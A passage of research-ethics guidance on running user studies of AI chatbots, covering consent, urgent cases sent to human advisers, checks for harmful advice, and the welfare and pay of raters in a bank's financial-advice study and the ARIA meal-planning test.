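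The bank should get customers' consent before assigning them to a group. Customers need to know that the type of help they get will be chosen at random, that the chatbot can be wrong, who will read their conversations and that they can leave without losing access to advice. Someone facing eviction next week shouldn't depend on an experimental chatbot or a website, so the bank should send urgent cases straight to a human adviser. An adviser should also check the other conversations promptly and contact anyone who received harmful advice. Before the study starts, the bank should decide what level of harm would make it stop early.

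Even a test that looks harmless can put people at risk. ARIA's field testers planned meals around their own dietary needs, and a tester with a nut allergy might later cook an unsafe recipe from the test. Warning testers beforehand may make them more suspicious than ordinary users, so researchers should also correct any dangerous answers before testers leave.

Raters need protection as well. Reading about evictions and suicidal thoughts all day can be distressing, so they should know what the material contains, be able to skip a conversation and have someone to talk to. The bank should pay them for their time, because paying for each verdict would reward rushing. It should also pay people who skip conversations or admit to using AI, or they will have a reason to hide it.
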